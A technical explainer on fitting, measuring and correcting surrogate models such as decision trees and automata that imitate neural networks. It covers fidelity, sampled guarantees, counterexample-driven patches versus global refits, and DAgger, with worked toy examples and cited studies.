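# Patching or refitting a surrogate model when it disagrees with the network it imitates

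## What is a surrogate model, and what does a disagreement with the network show?

A surrogate model is a small, readable model that imitates a larger one. Here the larger model is a trained neural network, called the *original network*. The surrogate is usually a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer) or a rule list (if-then rules checked in a fixed order, where the first match decides the answer). A network computes its answer from many numerical weights, and reading them rarely explains the answer, whereas anyone can trace an input through a short tree by hand. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a user can reason directly with the surrogate instead of querying the network.

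The practice is about thirty years old. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by querying a trained network. On all four datasets in the paper, the networks classified new cases more accurately than trees built directly from the data, so choosing a readable model meant losing accuracy. Copying the network into a tree recovered part of that loss. On heart-disease records, the network was 84.5% accurate, TREPAN's tree was 81.8% accurate, and a tree built directly from the records by the standard C4.5 algorithm was 71.0% accurate.

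### How the fit works

Someone first collects inputs x₁, …, xₙ. The original network f then labels each one with its own answer. Finally a fitting algorithm searches the *surrogate class* G, meaning the set of models it may choose from (all trees of depth four, say), for the member that disagrees with those labels least often:

$$\hat g = \arg\min_{g \in G} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) \neq f(x_i)]$$

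The bracketed term is 1 when the surrogate and the network disagree and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't use the true answers, so if the network classifies a healthy patient as sick, a perfect surrogate does too.

Labels are easy to get, because the network can label any input. An ordinary tree algorithm divides its data at every split, so it has few examples left near the bottom of the tree and chooses splits poorly there. TREPAN added generated inputs to the training examples, all satisfying the conditions on the path so far, so that it considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each split. But it drew each feature's value separately, from that feature's distribution in the training data, so the generated inputs could combine values that seldom occur together in practice.

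Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, used decision trees as surrogates for networks that steer teams of simulated drones. The drones exchange messages while hunting for three targets on a 20-by-20 grid. Farooq and Iqbal wanted to verify safety properties, such as a limit on the chance of a collision, but judged direct verification of the networks intractable. So they ran 1,000 episodes, recorded 100,000 pairs of a situation and the action the network chose in it, and fitted trees to those pairs. They then gave the trees to a model checker, software that computes the probability of a system reaching a given state. On another 20,000 pairs not used in the fit, the trees for a five-drone team chose the network's action 97.9% of the time.

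To reach that figure, Farooq and Iqbal had to design 50 features by hand. Trees of the same depth, 15, agreed with the network only 78.2% of the time when given the drones' raw observations. Agreement also rose with depth, from 91.2% at depth 10 to 98.3% at depth 20. A depth-15 tree has about 1,800 internal nodes, too many to read easily, and for auditing they suggest extracting subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes around the dangerous decisions. They fitted the trees with CART, a standard algorithm that picks splits one at a time, so the result only approximates the minimiser in the formula. Exact solvers exist for small trees, and the survey suggests using the network's outputs as their labels.

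### Fidelity and the distribution behind it

The usual measure of a surrogate is its *fidelity*: the share of inputs from a stated distribution D on which surrogate and network give the same answer,

$$\mathrm{Fid}_D(g) = \Pr_{x \sim D}[\,g(x) = f(x)\,]$$

In practice, people estimate fidelity by counting agreements on a held-out sample, as Farooq and Iqbal did. Fidelity is defined only relative to a distribution D, and changing D can change the number drastically even when both models stay the same. People usually take D to be the distribution of inputs the network receives in use. Inputs drawn from this reference distribution are called *typical inputs* below.

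Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, show how far fidelity can drop on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small language models to close nested brackets correctly, then simplified the models' internal representations, in one case to as few as four dimensions. On new sentences with familiar bracket structures, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On unfamiliar structures, the original still did almost perfectly, but the simplified model deviated considerably from it. These simplified models were compressed networks rather than trees, but the measurement problem is the same. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, finds something similar with a linear surrogate for a network trained on California housing data. The surrogate reproduced about 65% of the variance in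 the network's output on the middle 80% of incomes, but 28.9% on the poorest tenth.

High fidelity also doesn't show that the surrogate is good at the underlying task. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh's linear surrogate reproduced 92% of the variance in the network's output, yet it predicted the actual costs worse than a linear model fitted to them directly (R² of 0.67 against 0.78; the network itself reached 0.87). Matching outputs also don't show that the surrogate works the same way as the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that stand-ins for a network's internals may contain circuits that the original lacks. The rest of this report considers only whether the surrogate reproduces the network's answers.

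### A running example

Later sections return to the following hypothetical example. The input x is a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The original network outputs 0 below x = 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upward, except in a band from 0.90 to 0.92, where it outputs 0. Each surrogate in the class has a single threshold t and outputs 1 if x is at least t, and 0 otherwise.

The best threshold is t = 0.5. With it, the surrogate agrees with the network outside the band and disagrees inside it. Since the band holds 2% of the inputs, the surrogate's fidelity is 98%. Moving t slightly in either direction only adds disagreements, and moving it far enough right to match the network inside the band would make the surrogate wrong on everything between 0.5 and 0.90. No surrogate in this class can therefore exceed 98% fidelity, however much data the fit uses.

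The surrogate's 98% fidelity depends on D. On inputs uniform between 0.85 and 0.95, its fidelity is 80%, because the band fills a fifth of that range. On inputs from the band alone, its fidelity is zero.

### What a sampled guarantee covers

Counting agreements on a sample gives an estimate of the surrogate's fidelity. For a surrogate that is already fixed, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of that estimate. With 20,000 independent test inputs, the measured fidelity lies within one percentage point of the true one with 95% confidence. Farooq and Iqbal's pairs come from episodes in which one situation leads to the next, so they are not fully independent and the real margin is probably wider. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses an additive guarantee of this kind to score candidate trees.

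It is harder to guarantee a surrogate's fidelity using the data it was fitted to, because the algorithm has already picked the surrogate that looks best on those data. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, handle this with the PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework. A PAC guarantee with tolerances ε and δ means that the surrogate's fidelity is at least 1 − ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample.

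If a surrogate has true fidelity below 1 − ε, the chance that it matches the network on all m independent draws from D is less than (1 − ε)^m. The class contains |G| surrogates, so the chance that at least one such surrogate matches on every draw is at most |G|(1 − ε)^m. When m is large enough to make this bound less than δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every surrogate that matches the whole sample has true fidelity at least 1 − ε, including the one the algorithm returned. The required sample size grows only logarithmically with |G|.

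Real surrogates rarely match the whole sample, so Ozaki and colleagues extend the result to surrogates that miss up to k of the m inputs. They test it on language models that fill in "he" or "she" in sentences about a person's birth period, region and occupation. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, a tree with 18 internal nodes needs 321 samples if it must match them all and 546 if it may miss 15. Their general formula should be checked against the argument above before reuse, because for k = 0 it gives too small a sample size when the class is tiny. For two candidate surrogates and ε = δ = 0.1, it gives 7 samples, while the textbook bound gives 30. The sample sizes in their table are correct if their count of the trees is.

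The case study's template yields only 360 sentences, so asking the language model about all of them would have given the exact fidelity with about as much work as the guarantee took. The method is useful when the input space is too large to enumerate, as most are.

Even where it applies, such a guarantee leaves out a lot:

- It concerns D and nothing else. If the inputs in use drift away from D, it lapses.
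- It is an average. An ε of 0.2 permits disagreement on a fifth of all inputs, and they may all sit in one place. In the running example, a guarantee of at least 95% fidelity would be perfectly true of the threshold at 0.5, which is wrong on every input in the band.
- It needs a surrogate that does well on the sample. Ozaki and colleagues assume that the class contains an exact copy of the network. The counting argument works without that assumption, but then there may be no surrogate with few enough misses for it to apply to.
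- It needs independent draws from D. Inputs that someone went looking for because the models disagree on them are no such thing.

The last item matters most in the following sections. Ozaki and colleagues encounter it when they consider generating extra inputs for particular leaves, as TREPAN does. They note that this would change the sample space, and that someone would have to work out how to adapt the guarantee.

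Where a surrogate disagrees with its network can matter more than how often. Farooq and Iqbal's trees disagreed with their networks in 2.1% of situations. Of these, 68% involved a drone with at least three neighbours in communication range, and only 7% involved a drone within two cells of another. So the collision estimate carried over well from tree to network (0.3% against 0.2%), while the estimated chance of capturing all three targets carried over less well (43.8% against 48.2%). Fidelity alone could not have shown this. The worst-case bound adds up the 2.1% over 200 time steps to get a maximum collision probability of about 4.2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Farooq and Iqbal instead simulated the networks for 10,000 episodes, all with uniformly random starting positions, and they warn that clustered or adversarial starts could behave differently.

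### Counterexamples and the loop

A *counterexample* is an input on which the surrogate and the network disagree, labelled with the network's answer. A single counterexample proves that the two models are not equivalent, but they can agree on every input in a finite sample and still differ elsewhere in a larger space. In the running example, a random sample of 100 inputs misses the band about 13% of the time (0.98 to the power 100), and the threshold then matches the network on every sampled input.

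A counterexample doesn't show which model is more accurate about the world. On the richest tenth of incomes in the housing data, Eshbaugh's surrogate had smaller errors than the network. The label still comes from the network, because the surrogate's task is to reproduce it. A single counterexample also doesn't show how many others surround it, how often typical inputs fall among them, or what caused the disagreement. The fit may have had too little data there, or there may be no model in the surrogate's class that can get this input right without getting others wrong. More data fixes only the first problem. Every counterexample in the running example lies in the band and has the second cause.

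The simplest way to find counterexamples is to draw more typical inputs and compare the surrogate's answers with the network's, which finds common disagreements quickly and rare ones slowly. A solver, software that searches a bounded space of inputs by logical deduction, can find a rare one directly. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), a solver checked a short program that was meant to describe how part of a language model picks a closing quotation mark. It returned a three-symbol input, a quotation mark between two exclamation marks, on which the model chose a single quote and the program a double one. But exact search can take a lot of computation. The survey cites a proof that even deciding whether one tree is equivalent to a given ensemble of trees is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

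The *refinement loop* consists of fitting a surrogate, searching for a disagreement with the network, correcting the surrogate, and repeating the search and correction. The loop can also run while the system is in use. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, 2026) applies it to a simulated warehouse robot, where a tree imitates a large language model that decides what to do when the robot gets stuck. The tree answers when a trusted rule covers the situation, and the language model answers otherwise. If the language model's answer contradicts an existing rule, the algorithm splits that rule. After 200 practice layouts, the trees from three runs handled 18, 19 and 18 of 20 new layouts correctly with no further calls to the language model. The language model alone handled 16, 15 and 18.

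However, once a rule counts as trusted, the system no longer queries the language model about the situations that rule covers, so disagreements there go unnoticed. Ceder and colleagues compensate by replaying episodes without the robot's interventions and retiring rules that don't help. This tests whether a rule works, but not whether it matches the language model it came from.

The "correct" step of the loop can take two forms. A *local patch* changes the surrogate's answer only inside a chosen region, its *scope*, for instance through an exception rule or an extra split at one leaf of a tree. A *global refit* adds the counterexamples to the old data and fits the whole surrogate again, so any part of it may change. For the toy network, a patch could add the rule "between 0.90 and 0.92, answer 0" and leave the threshold unchanged. A refit within the same class cannot add an exception, so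 it can only move the threshold or leave it in place.

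## How does a local patch correct a disagreement?

A local patch needs a new answer and a scope. The network's label on the counterexample supplies the answer. The scope is harder to choose, because it requires guessing from a single input how far the disagreement extends around it. If the scope is too narrow, the patch fixes almost nothing, and if it is too wide, the patch breaks answers that were right.

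### Where the patch goes

In a rule list, the first matching rule decides the answer, so a new rule at the top overrides the rules below it for every input it matches. The toy surrogate, written as a rule list, is "if x is at least 0.5, answer 1; otherwise answer 0". The patch adds "if x is between 0.90 and 0.92, answer 0" at the top. If this exception came second, it would never apply, because the rule for x ≥ 0.5 already catches every input in the band. Once a list has several exceptions, a new one at the top can also override part of an older one.

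A decision tree sends each input to exactly one leaf, so another way to patch is to replace the leaf that gave the wrong answer with a further question. The toy tree's only question is whether x is at least 0.5, and its "yes" leaf is wrong in the band. Isolating the band takes two more questions, "is x at least 0.90?" and "is x at least 0.92?", because the first alone would also include everything from 0.92 to 1. In general, a box in d features needs up to 2d questions, or fewer where the leaf's own borders already form some of the box's sides. Splitting a leaf can't change the answer for any input outside it, so an earlier audit of the rest of the tree still holds. But a disagreement that spreads over three leaves needs three patches.

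An override at the root covers that case with one condition, placed above the whole tree. Inputs inside the scope get the new answer, and the rest go on to the old tree. But the tree now checks every input against that condition, including inputs that have nothing to do with the patch. After twenty overrides, a reader has to work through twenty exceptions before reaching the old tree.

The new answer need not be a constant. *Rule Mining for Correcting Classification Models* (2023) describes a framework, itself named patching, which finds the regions where a classifier tends to err and uses a second model to predict again for inputs inside them. A patch can also add a correction to the old output. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, do this with a trained controller that divides the possible situations into a finite number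 of cells and takes one action per cell:

$$\pi'(x) = \pi_0(x) + \sum_{q \in Q_r} g_q(x)\,\Delta_q$$

Here π₀ is the old controller, Q_r is the set of cells to repair, g_q(x) is 1 when x lies in cell q and 0 otherwise, and Δ_q is the correction for that cell. The sum is zero outside the repaired cells, so the controller behaves exactly as before there. This controller is the trained system rather than a surrogate, but the construction would work equally well on a surrogate.

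### Splitting a state

Surrogates for recurrent networks need a different kind of patch. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its state, a vector of numbers, after each symbol. A natural surrogate is a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states, each labeled accept or reject, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, build a surrogate automaton for a recurrent network with L\*, a 1987 algorithm that learns through two kinds of query. The first is whether the target accepts a particular string, which can be checked by running the trained network. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct. Checking this exactly is probably intractable, so Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed automaton with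 a cruder one, which they build by dividing the network's state vectors into regions and treating each region as one state.

The two automata process the same strings in parallel. Suppose strings w₁ and w₂ end in the same region but in different states of the automaton that L\* proposed. L\* always proposes the smallest automaton for its language, so there is an ending s that the proposed automaton accepts after one string and rejects after the other. The crude automaton treats w₁s and w₂s alike, so at least one of the automata is wrong. Weiss and colleagues run w₁s and w₂s through the network to find out which. If the network contradicts the proposed automaton on either string, that string goes back to L\* as a counterexample. Otherwise, the network distinguishes w₁ from w₂, so the region is too coarse and they split it.

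The method splits a region with a support vector machine, a classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the points on either side. The boundary separates the state vector that caused the conflict from those that had reached the region earlier. Each split after the first adds exactly one state and leaves the other regions unchanged. The first split cuts along as many as ten dimensions at once, because the method starts from a single region and might otherwise accept a tiny, wrong automaton.

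This patch is local in the space of the network's state vectors, but it can affect infinitely many inputs, because any string that passes through the split region may now end in a different state. The split also applies only to the crude automaton. Weiss and colleagues return the automaton from L\*, which they found to be more accurate. When L\* receives a counterexample, it rebuilds the smallest automaton consistent with all the network's outputs so far, which is closer to a refit than to a patch.

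How much one correction achieves depends on the counterexample. Weiss and colleagues trained networks to recognise balanced parentheses, and each counterexample led L\* to add one more level of nesting to its automaton. Within 400 seconds, the automaton for one network handled nesting to depth 8 and matched the network on 99.98% of its training strings. When the counterexamples came from random strings, the automaton reached only depth 2 and matched on 87.12%. No finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting, so if a network had fully learned the rule, there would always be another counterexample, each adding one more level. Long counterexamples often made the automaton grow very large without generalising well, so the method always returns the shortest one available.

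Sometimes repeated corrections don't produce a useful surrogate. One network learned to recognise simple email addresses and scored 100% on its 2,000 test strings, but the automaton built to imitate it grew to 134 states and was still nearly random on the training set. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something that no small automaton can represent.

### The effect on fidelity

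For a patch with a known scope, the change in fidelity follows from a short calculation. Suppose the surrogate g answers a everywhere in a region R, and the patched surrogate g′ answers b there and agrees with g elsewhere. The fidelity of each splits into a part outside R and a part inside:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_D(g) = \Pr(x \notin R,\ g(x) = f(x)) + \Pr(x \in R,\ f(x) = a)$$

$$\mathrm{Fid}_D(g') = \Pr(x \notin R,\ g(x) = f(x)) + \Pr(x \in R,\ f(x) = b)$$

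The parts outside R are identical and cancel. Writing p(R) for the probability that a typical input falls in R, the difference is

$$\mathrm{Fid}_D(g') - \mathrm{Fid}_D(g) = p(R)\,\big[\Pr(f(x) = b \mid x \in R) - \Pr(f(x) = a \mid x \in R)\big]$$

If there are only two possible answers and q is the share of R on which the network answers b, the bracket equals 2q − 1. The patch then raises fidelity whenever the network answers b on more than half of the typical inputs in R. With three or more answers, b only needs a larger share than a, because the surrogate is wrong both before and after the patch on inputs where the network gives some other answer. If a root override covers leaves that gave different answers, the share to subtract is the share of R that the old surrogate got right.

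The toy network shows how much a patch's scope matters. The surrogate with its threshold at 0.5 has 98% fidelity, and x = 0.91 is a counterexample with the label 0. All four patches below correct it.

| Scope of the patch (new answer 0) | p(R) | Share of R where the network answers 0 | Change in fidelity | New fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.92, the exact band | 2% | 100% | +2 points | 100% |
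| 0.9095 to 0.9105 | 0.1% | 100% | +0.1 points | 98.1% |
| 0.90 to 0.94 | 4% | 50% | 0 | 98% |
| everything above 0.90 | 10% | 20% | −6 points | 92% |

The patch on the exact band makes the surrogate match the network perfectly, which no choice of threshold could do. The narrow patch is correct wherever it applies, but covering the band would take at least twenty patches of that size. The patch from 0.90 to 0.94 leaves fidelity unchanged because it corrects the band but introduces errors in an equally wide stretch next to it. The widest patch lowers fidelity, gaining 0.02 by correcting the band and losing 0.08 by introducing errors outside it.

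Testing only on counterexamples would hide the damage. The widest patch scores 100% on inputs from the band, the same as the perfect patch. The damage shows up only on typical inputs between 0.92 and 1, where the original surrogate was correct, so a search for disagreements would not have found them.

Real patches usually fix some answers and break others. *SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) turns written policies into trees of plain-language questions, which a model answers one at a time. One advertising policy for Chinese online shops forbids claims that a product makes people taller, unless the claim concerns minors' development. When the model was asked about this rule in a single question, it flagged 42 of 65 listings, 24 of them wrongly. Gao and colleagues then split the rule into a question about the claim and a separate question about the exemption. Wrong flags fell from 24 to 5,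 but the tree missed three real violations that the single question had caught. Total errors fell from 24 to 8, and accuracy on this rule rose from 63% to 88%. These figures measure accuracy rather than fidelity, because the labels came from human annotators and not a network, but a patch's net effect on fidelity is also the number of answers it fixes minus the number it breaks. The sample is small, and a moderation team might mind missed violations more than wrong flags.

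The sum also works for a full rebuild if R stands for all the inputs whose answer changed. When Gao and colleagues rebuilt another tree with extra questions, 975 of 8,276 test answers went from wrong to right and 701 went from right to wrong. The net gain was 3.3 points, though at least a fifth of all the answers changed.

### Setting the scope by querying the network

Nobody knows in advance how often the network answers b inside a candidate region, but it will label any input, so estimating the share is cheap:

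1. Propose a region R around the counterexample, such as the whole leaf or a box inside it.
2. Collect typical inputs that fall in R.
3. Label them with the network and count how often it gives the new answer and how often the old one.
4. If the new answer isn't clearly ahead, shrink R and repeat.

Suppose the candidate region for the toy surrogate is everything above 0.90. Fifty typical inputs from that range would include about 10 zeros and 40 ones, enough to reject the patch. With only five inputs, there is about a 6% chance that at least three come from the band, which would make the patch look like an improvement.

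This count has to exclude the counterexamples. A search for disagreements above 0.90 returns only points in the band, because the surrogate is right everywhere else in that range. Ten such points, all labelled 0, would suggest that the network outputs 0 throughout the range, when the true share is a fifth. More searching only adds points of the same kind.

Collecting typical inputs takes longer when few of them fall in the region. If R holds 2% of typical inputs, finding 60 inside it takes about 3,000 draws, although only those 60 need labels. Generating inputs directly inside R is quicker, but as with TREPAN, they may not resemble typical ones, and the count would then apply to the wrong distribution.

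Once the surrogate appears correct in the middle of a region, bisection can locate the region's edges. In the toy example, the network outputs 1 at 0.85 and 0 at 0.91, so its output changes somewhere between them. Each query at the midpoint halves the remaining gap, and ten queries locate the lower edge to within 0.00006. Ten more between 0.91 and 1 locate the upper edge almost as precisely. With those twenty queries, the patched surrogate reaches more than 99.98% fidelity. Bisection finds only one change in output between two points, so it is still worth sampling the inside of the region afterwards to look for others.

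*Genos* (2024) sets the scope of a patch similarly. It extracts rules from a trained model that detects intrusions in computer traffic, and patches the rules when they raise false alarms. The method groups the false alarms at a leaf by which of the rule's limits they break. It then estimates where the source model's decision boundary lies around each group and writes a new rule that extends to that boundary, so the patch covers more than the alarms that prompted it. The method can't produce a patch if the source model also treats the traffic as an intrusion, because the rules have then copied the model's error and there is no disagreement to correct.

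Sometimes no scope for the patch works, because the surrogate represents the counterexample the same way as inputs that need the old answer. The tree that Ceder and colleagues built for a warehouse robot sorts every situation into bins on thirteen features. If the language model it imitates gives different answers for two situations in the same bins, the newer answer replaces the older one. Kresse and colleagues face the same problem when two safety requirements call for different actions in one cell. Their algorithm first searches for a set of actions that satisfies every requirement together. If none exists, it goes back a step in time and searches for an earlier action that avoids the conflict. A surrogate that only has to reproduce answers can't do this, so the error remains unless the surrogate gets a finer feature.

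### A repaired Pong player

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, patched a tree and proved that the patched tree was safe. They used a simplified version of Pong, in which a ball bounces on a screen 30 units wide and 20 high. The player moves a paddle along the bottom to keep the ball in play. The player sees five numbers (the ball's position and velocity, each in two directions, and the paddle's position) and chooses left, right or stay.

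Bastani and colleagues trained a network to play a game, then fitted a decision tree to it with their algorithm VIPER, which gives extra weight to situations where a wrong move does more harm. The 31-node tree and the network both lasted the maximum 250 time steps in all 50 test games.

They then tried to prove that the tree never loses. The game's physics and the tree are both piecewise linear, so the whole system can be written as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". They wanted to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If that holds for one bounce, it holds for every later bounce. They gave the claim to a solver called Z3, which found a counterexample that fifty perfect games hadn't revealed. If the ball begins close to the screen's edge, the paddle swings back and forth and can fail to reach it.

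The network did not fail in this case. The game is deterministic, so if the network always makes the same move in the same state, the tree must have chosen a different move from the network somewhere on the way to the miss, though not necessarily at the starting position that Z3 returned.

Bastani and colleagues examined the case by hand and found a region where the tree made a clearly bad move. They added a node at the top of the tree that makes a safer move in that region, ran the solver again, and proved that no losing start remained. Each verification took under five seconds. Making the paddle one unit longer also removed the failure without changing the tree, but it changes the game, so it doesn't help someone who needs a surrogate for the original.

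The proof covers the tree in this toy game, for balls that start in the upper half and move at speeds within set limits. It doesn't cover fidelity. Bastani and colleagues chose the new move because it was safer, and they don't report whether the network makes the same move in that region, or how often the tree and network agreed before and after the patch. If the network moves differently there, the patch lowered fidelity while making the tree safer. They also note that they couldn't tell whether the network also loses from some starting positions.

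They had to repeat the whole proof even though the patch changed the tree's answer in only one region. The formula for fidelity holds the distribution of inputs fixed, but a player's moves affect which situations come next. A patched tree can lead the game into states that the old tree never reached, where an untouched leaf may give a bad answer. Anyone who patches a surrogate that acts over time should therefore measure fidelity again on the situations the patched version produces, as well as on the old ones.

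A person repaired the Pong tree by studying one failure, and Bastani and colleagues left automatic repair as an open problem. Kresse and colleagues automate it for their cell-based controllers. Their algorithm computes which states the controller can reach, finds those that lead to a failure, and looks for a different action. If no action helps at that step, it looks at earlier steps, because a car that is already too close and too fast can't avoid a collision by braking. After each repair, it recomputes the reachable states from the earliest step that the repair affects.

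The patches varied widely in size. For five cruise-control controllers, they altered 8.2% of behaviour on average when the algorithm was given in advance the states where a collision is unavoidable. Fine-tuning controllers of the same type on the failures altered 96.9%. In a car-steering task, the controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier couldn't certify it until the algorithm had changed 39 cells. The simulated runs almost never visited some of the repaired regions, and Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether those repairs prevent rare real failures or only satisfy a conservative verifier. In either case, p(R) is close to zero on those runs, so these patches would barely change a fidelity score.

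### Patches that rest on few labels

The warehouse tree of Ceder and colleagues consists almost entirely of patches, each based on little evidence. Every two seconds the system summarises the robot's situation and reduces the summary to the thirteen binned features, always in the same order. When no rule covers a situation, the algorithm creates one from the language model's answer. The new rule starts out broad, with conditions on only the first three features, or a few more if the answer depends on a later one. If the language model later gives a different answer within the rule's scope, the algorithm finds the first feature on which the two situations differ and splits the rule there. A matching answer adds support for the rule. The algorithm treats a rule as reliable once the language model has confirmed it in two separate episodes.

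Setting scopes this way takes little work, because only a contradiction triggers a split. But a rule can become trusted before the language model has processed inputs from much of the rule's scope, and after that no more answers arrive that could contradict it.

One of the first rules in every run was to wait whenever the robot was moving and a moving obstacle, usually a pedestrian, was on its route. Early evidence supported the rule because the system scored each recovery by whether the robot made a metre of progress soon afterwards. Waiting almost always scored well, since pedestrians walk on, but the robot would often have got going just as soon without it. Trees that kept the rule produced about 500 waits over 200 practice layouts, compared with 148 from a set of hand-written rules. Most of the extra waits only delayed the robot. But in some layouts the obstacle had broken down and would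 never move, and the robot kept waiting until its time ran out instead of calling a person. In others, gates or a reversed start left no time to spare for waiting.

Ceder and colleagues identified the bad rule by re-running each episode in the simulator with one recovery replaced by "continue". A recovery counts as needed if the robot fails or arrives more than ten time steps later without it, as harmful if the robot arrives more than ten steps sooner or succeeds where it had failed, and as unnecessary if little changes. The system retires a rule once ten of its recoveries have been classed as unnecessary or harmful and at most one as needed. This removed the wait rule at the sixth episode in all three runs.

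| Version | Correct endings on 200 practice layouts | Waits ordered | Correct endings on 100 unseen layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation alone | 192 | 517 | 92 |
| With progress scores but no replay | 194 | 505 | 92.7 |
| Full method, with replay | 198 | 351 | 94.7 |
| Hand-written rules | 197 | 148 | 95 |

The figures are means over three runs, except for the hand-written rules, which Ceder and colleagues ran once. Distillation alone failed on the same eight layouts every time. In each run, the full method succeeded on five to seven of these and never failed on a layout where distillation alone succeeded. The gain is consistent but amounts to only six layouts in 200, all from one simulator. On the unseen layouts, one of the three full-method trees managed only 92, no better than distillation alone. Ceder and colleagues also haven't tested rule retirement and progress scoring separately,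 so it's unclear how much each contributes.

Two confirmations are very little evidence about a whole region. Even if they were independent random draws from the rule's scope, which is a generous assumption because episodes often resemble each other, a rule that contradicts the language model on half of its scope would pass both checks one time in four. With two possible answers, a patch helps if the new answer is right on more than half of its scope. Five random labels that all agree are enough to claim that with 95% confidence, since 0.5⁵ is about 3%. Claiming that the patch is right on at least 95% of its scope takes 59 labels in a row without a miss. Rejecting a rule can take fewer labels than confirming it to that standard. If fewer than 74% of a rule's waits were unneeded, ten unneeded waits in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so the replay results were good grounds for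 retiring this rule.

Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a single edit helped. In *SemTree*, Gao and colleagues let a language model edit a tree one branch at a time, and the system measures accuracy on 128 cases after each edit. In one recorded session, rebuilding a branch lowered accuracy from 69.5% to 66.4%, a drop of four cases, and the model undid the change. It then rebuilt a different branch and reached 70.3%, one case more than before either edit. Undoing a harmful edit is sensible, but a gain of one case could easily be luck, and an editor that keeps whatever scores best on the same 128 cases will tend to collect lucky edits.

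More labels from the language model probably wouldn't have removed the wait rule, though. Ceder and colleagues tested this indirectly by sending the robot through the same layout six consecutive times. On the layouts with gates, replay labelled waiting behind pedestrians harmful 179 times and needed 17 times, and the system retired the rule in eight of nine runs. When the system queried the language model again about the same situation, the model tended to give the same answer as before, and in two runs the retired rule was back on the next visit. So the rule accurately copied the language model's answer but was bad for the robot, and retiring it improved the robot's success while making the tree less faithful to the language model.

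If the only goal is for the tree to match the language model, the system could keep querying the model on a small random share of the situations that trusted rules already cover, say one in twenty. Unlike counterexamples from a search, these would be a fair sample of the situations each rule covers, so they could go straight into the formula. This would take a few extra calls to the language model, and in these experiments all the calls for a 200-layout run cost less than two cents.

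## How does refitting on an augmented dataset work, and what else does it change?

Where a patch changes one region, a global refit replaces the whole surrogate. It has four steps:

1. Label the counterexamples z₁, …, z_k with the network's answers.
2. Add them to the n stored typical inputs, which already carry the network's labels.
3. Run the fitting algorithm from the beginning on all n + k inputs.
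4. Compare the new surrogate with the old one on inputs that neither fit used, and keep the better of the two.

The refit looks for the surrogate with the fewest disagreements over both groups of inputs:

$$\hat g' = \arg\min_{g \in G} \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) \neq f(x_i)] + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[g(z_j) \neq f(z_j)] \right]$$

Each counterexample has the same weight in the refit as a typical input, so the more counterexamples are added, the more typical inputs the surrogate will get wrong in order to fit them.

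The comparison in step 4 needs two held-out sets, one of typical inputs to measure fidelity and one of counterexamples to test whether the correction extends beyond the inputs used in the fit. It must also include the old surrogate, because a refit can be worse.

### Dataset aggregation

Another way to collect new inputs is to run the surrogate and record the inputs it encounters. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced this method as DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. DAgger fits a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to copy an expert that acts step by step. Here the policy is the surrogate and the expert is the original network.

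DAgger addresses compounding mistakes. Suppose a surrogate is fitted only on situations the network gets into, and it disagrees with the network on a share ε of them. One wrong move can take it into situations the data never covered, where it may keep failing. Over T steps, it can make up to T²ε extra mistakes. With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if each mistake stayed isolated.

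In DAgger's first round, the network acts and the algorithm fits a surrogate to the network's actions. In each later round, the newest surrogate acts, and the network labels each situation the surrogate reaches with the action the network would have taken there. The algorithm adds these pairs to the data from all earlier rounds and fits a new surrogate to the combined data. At the end, it returns the surrogate that did best on validation data. Unlike a search for counterexamples, DAgger also adds situations where the two models agree, so the new data are a fair sample of the situations the surrogate reaches when it acts.

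Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a simple linear controller copied a person's steering. Training on more of the person's own laps brought no improvement, because the laps all looked alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 inputs per round, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

In a Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a controller fitted to its play never learned what to do when already pressed against one. DAgger's controllers eventually learned to get free, but the early ones got stuck so often that the dataset filled up with inputs from the same few spots. Letting the expert make some of the moves in early rounds raised the average distance per stage from 2,980 to 3,030, out of roughly 4,250, and Ross and colleagues suspect the repeated inputs explain the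 difference.

DAgger has a theoretical guarantee if the loss (the score that the fit minimises) is bounded and strongly convex, which means roughly that it is bowl-shaped in the policy's parameters. Let ε_N be the average loss, over the situations from all N rounds, of the best single policy in the class. If N is roughly proportional to T, at least one of the N policies has a loss of at most ε_N + O(1/T) on the situations it produces itself. That policy need not be the last one, so DAgger selects among them on validation data. If no policy in the class suits all the rounds together, ε_N is large and the bound is weak.

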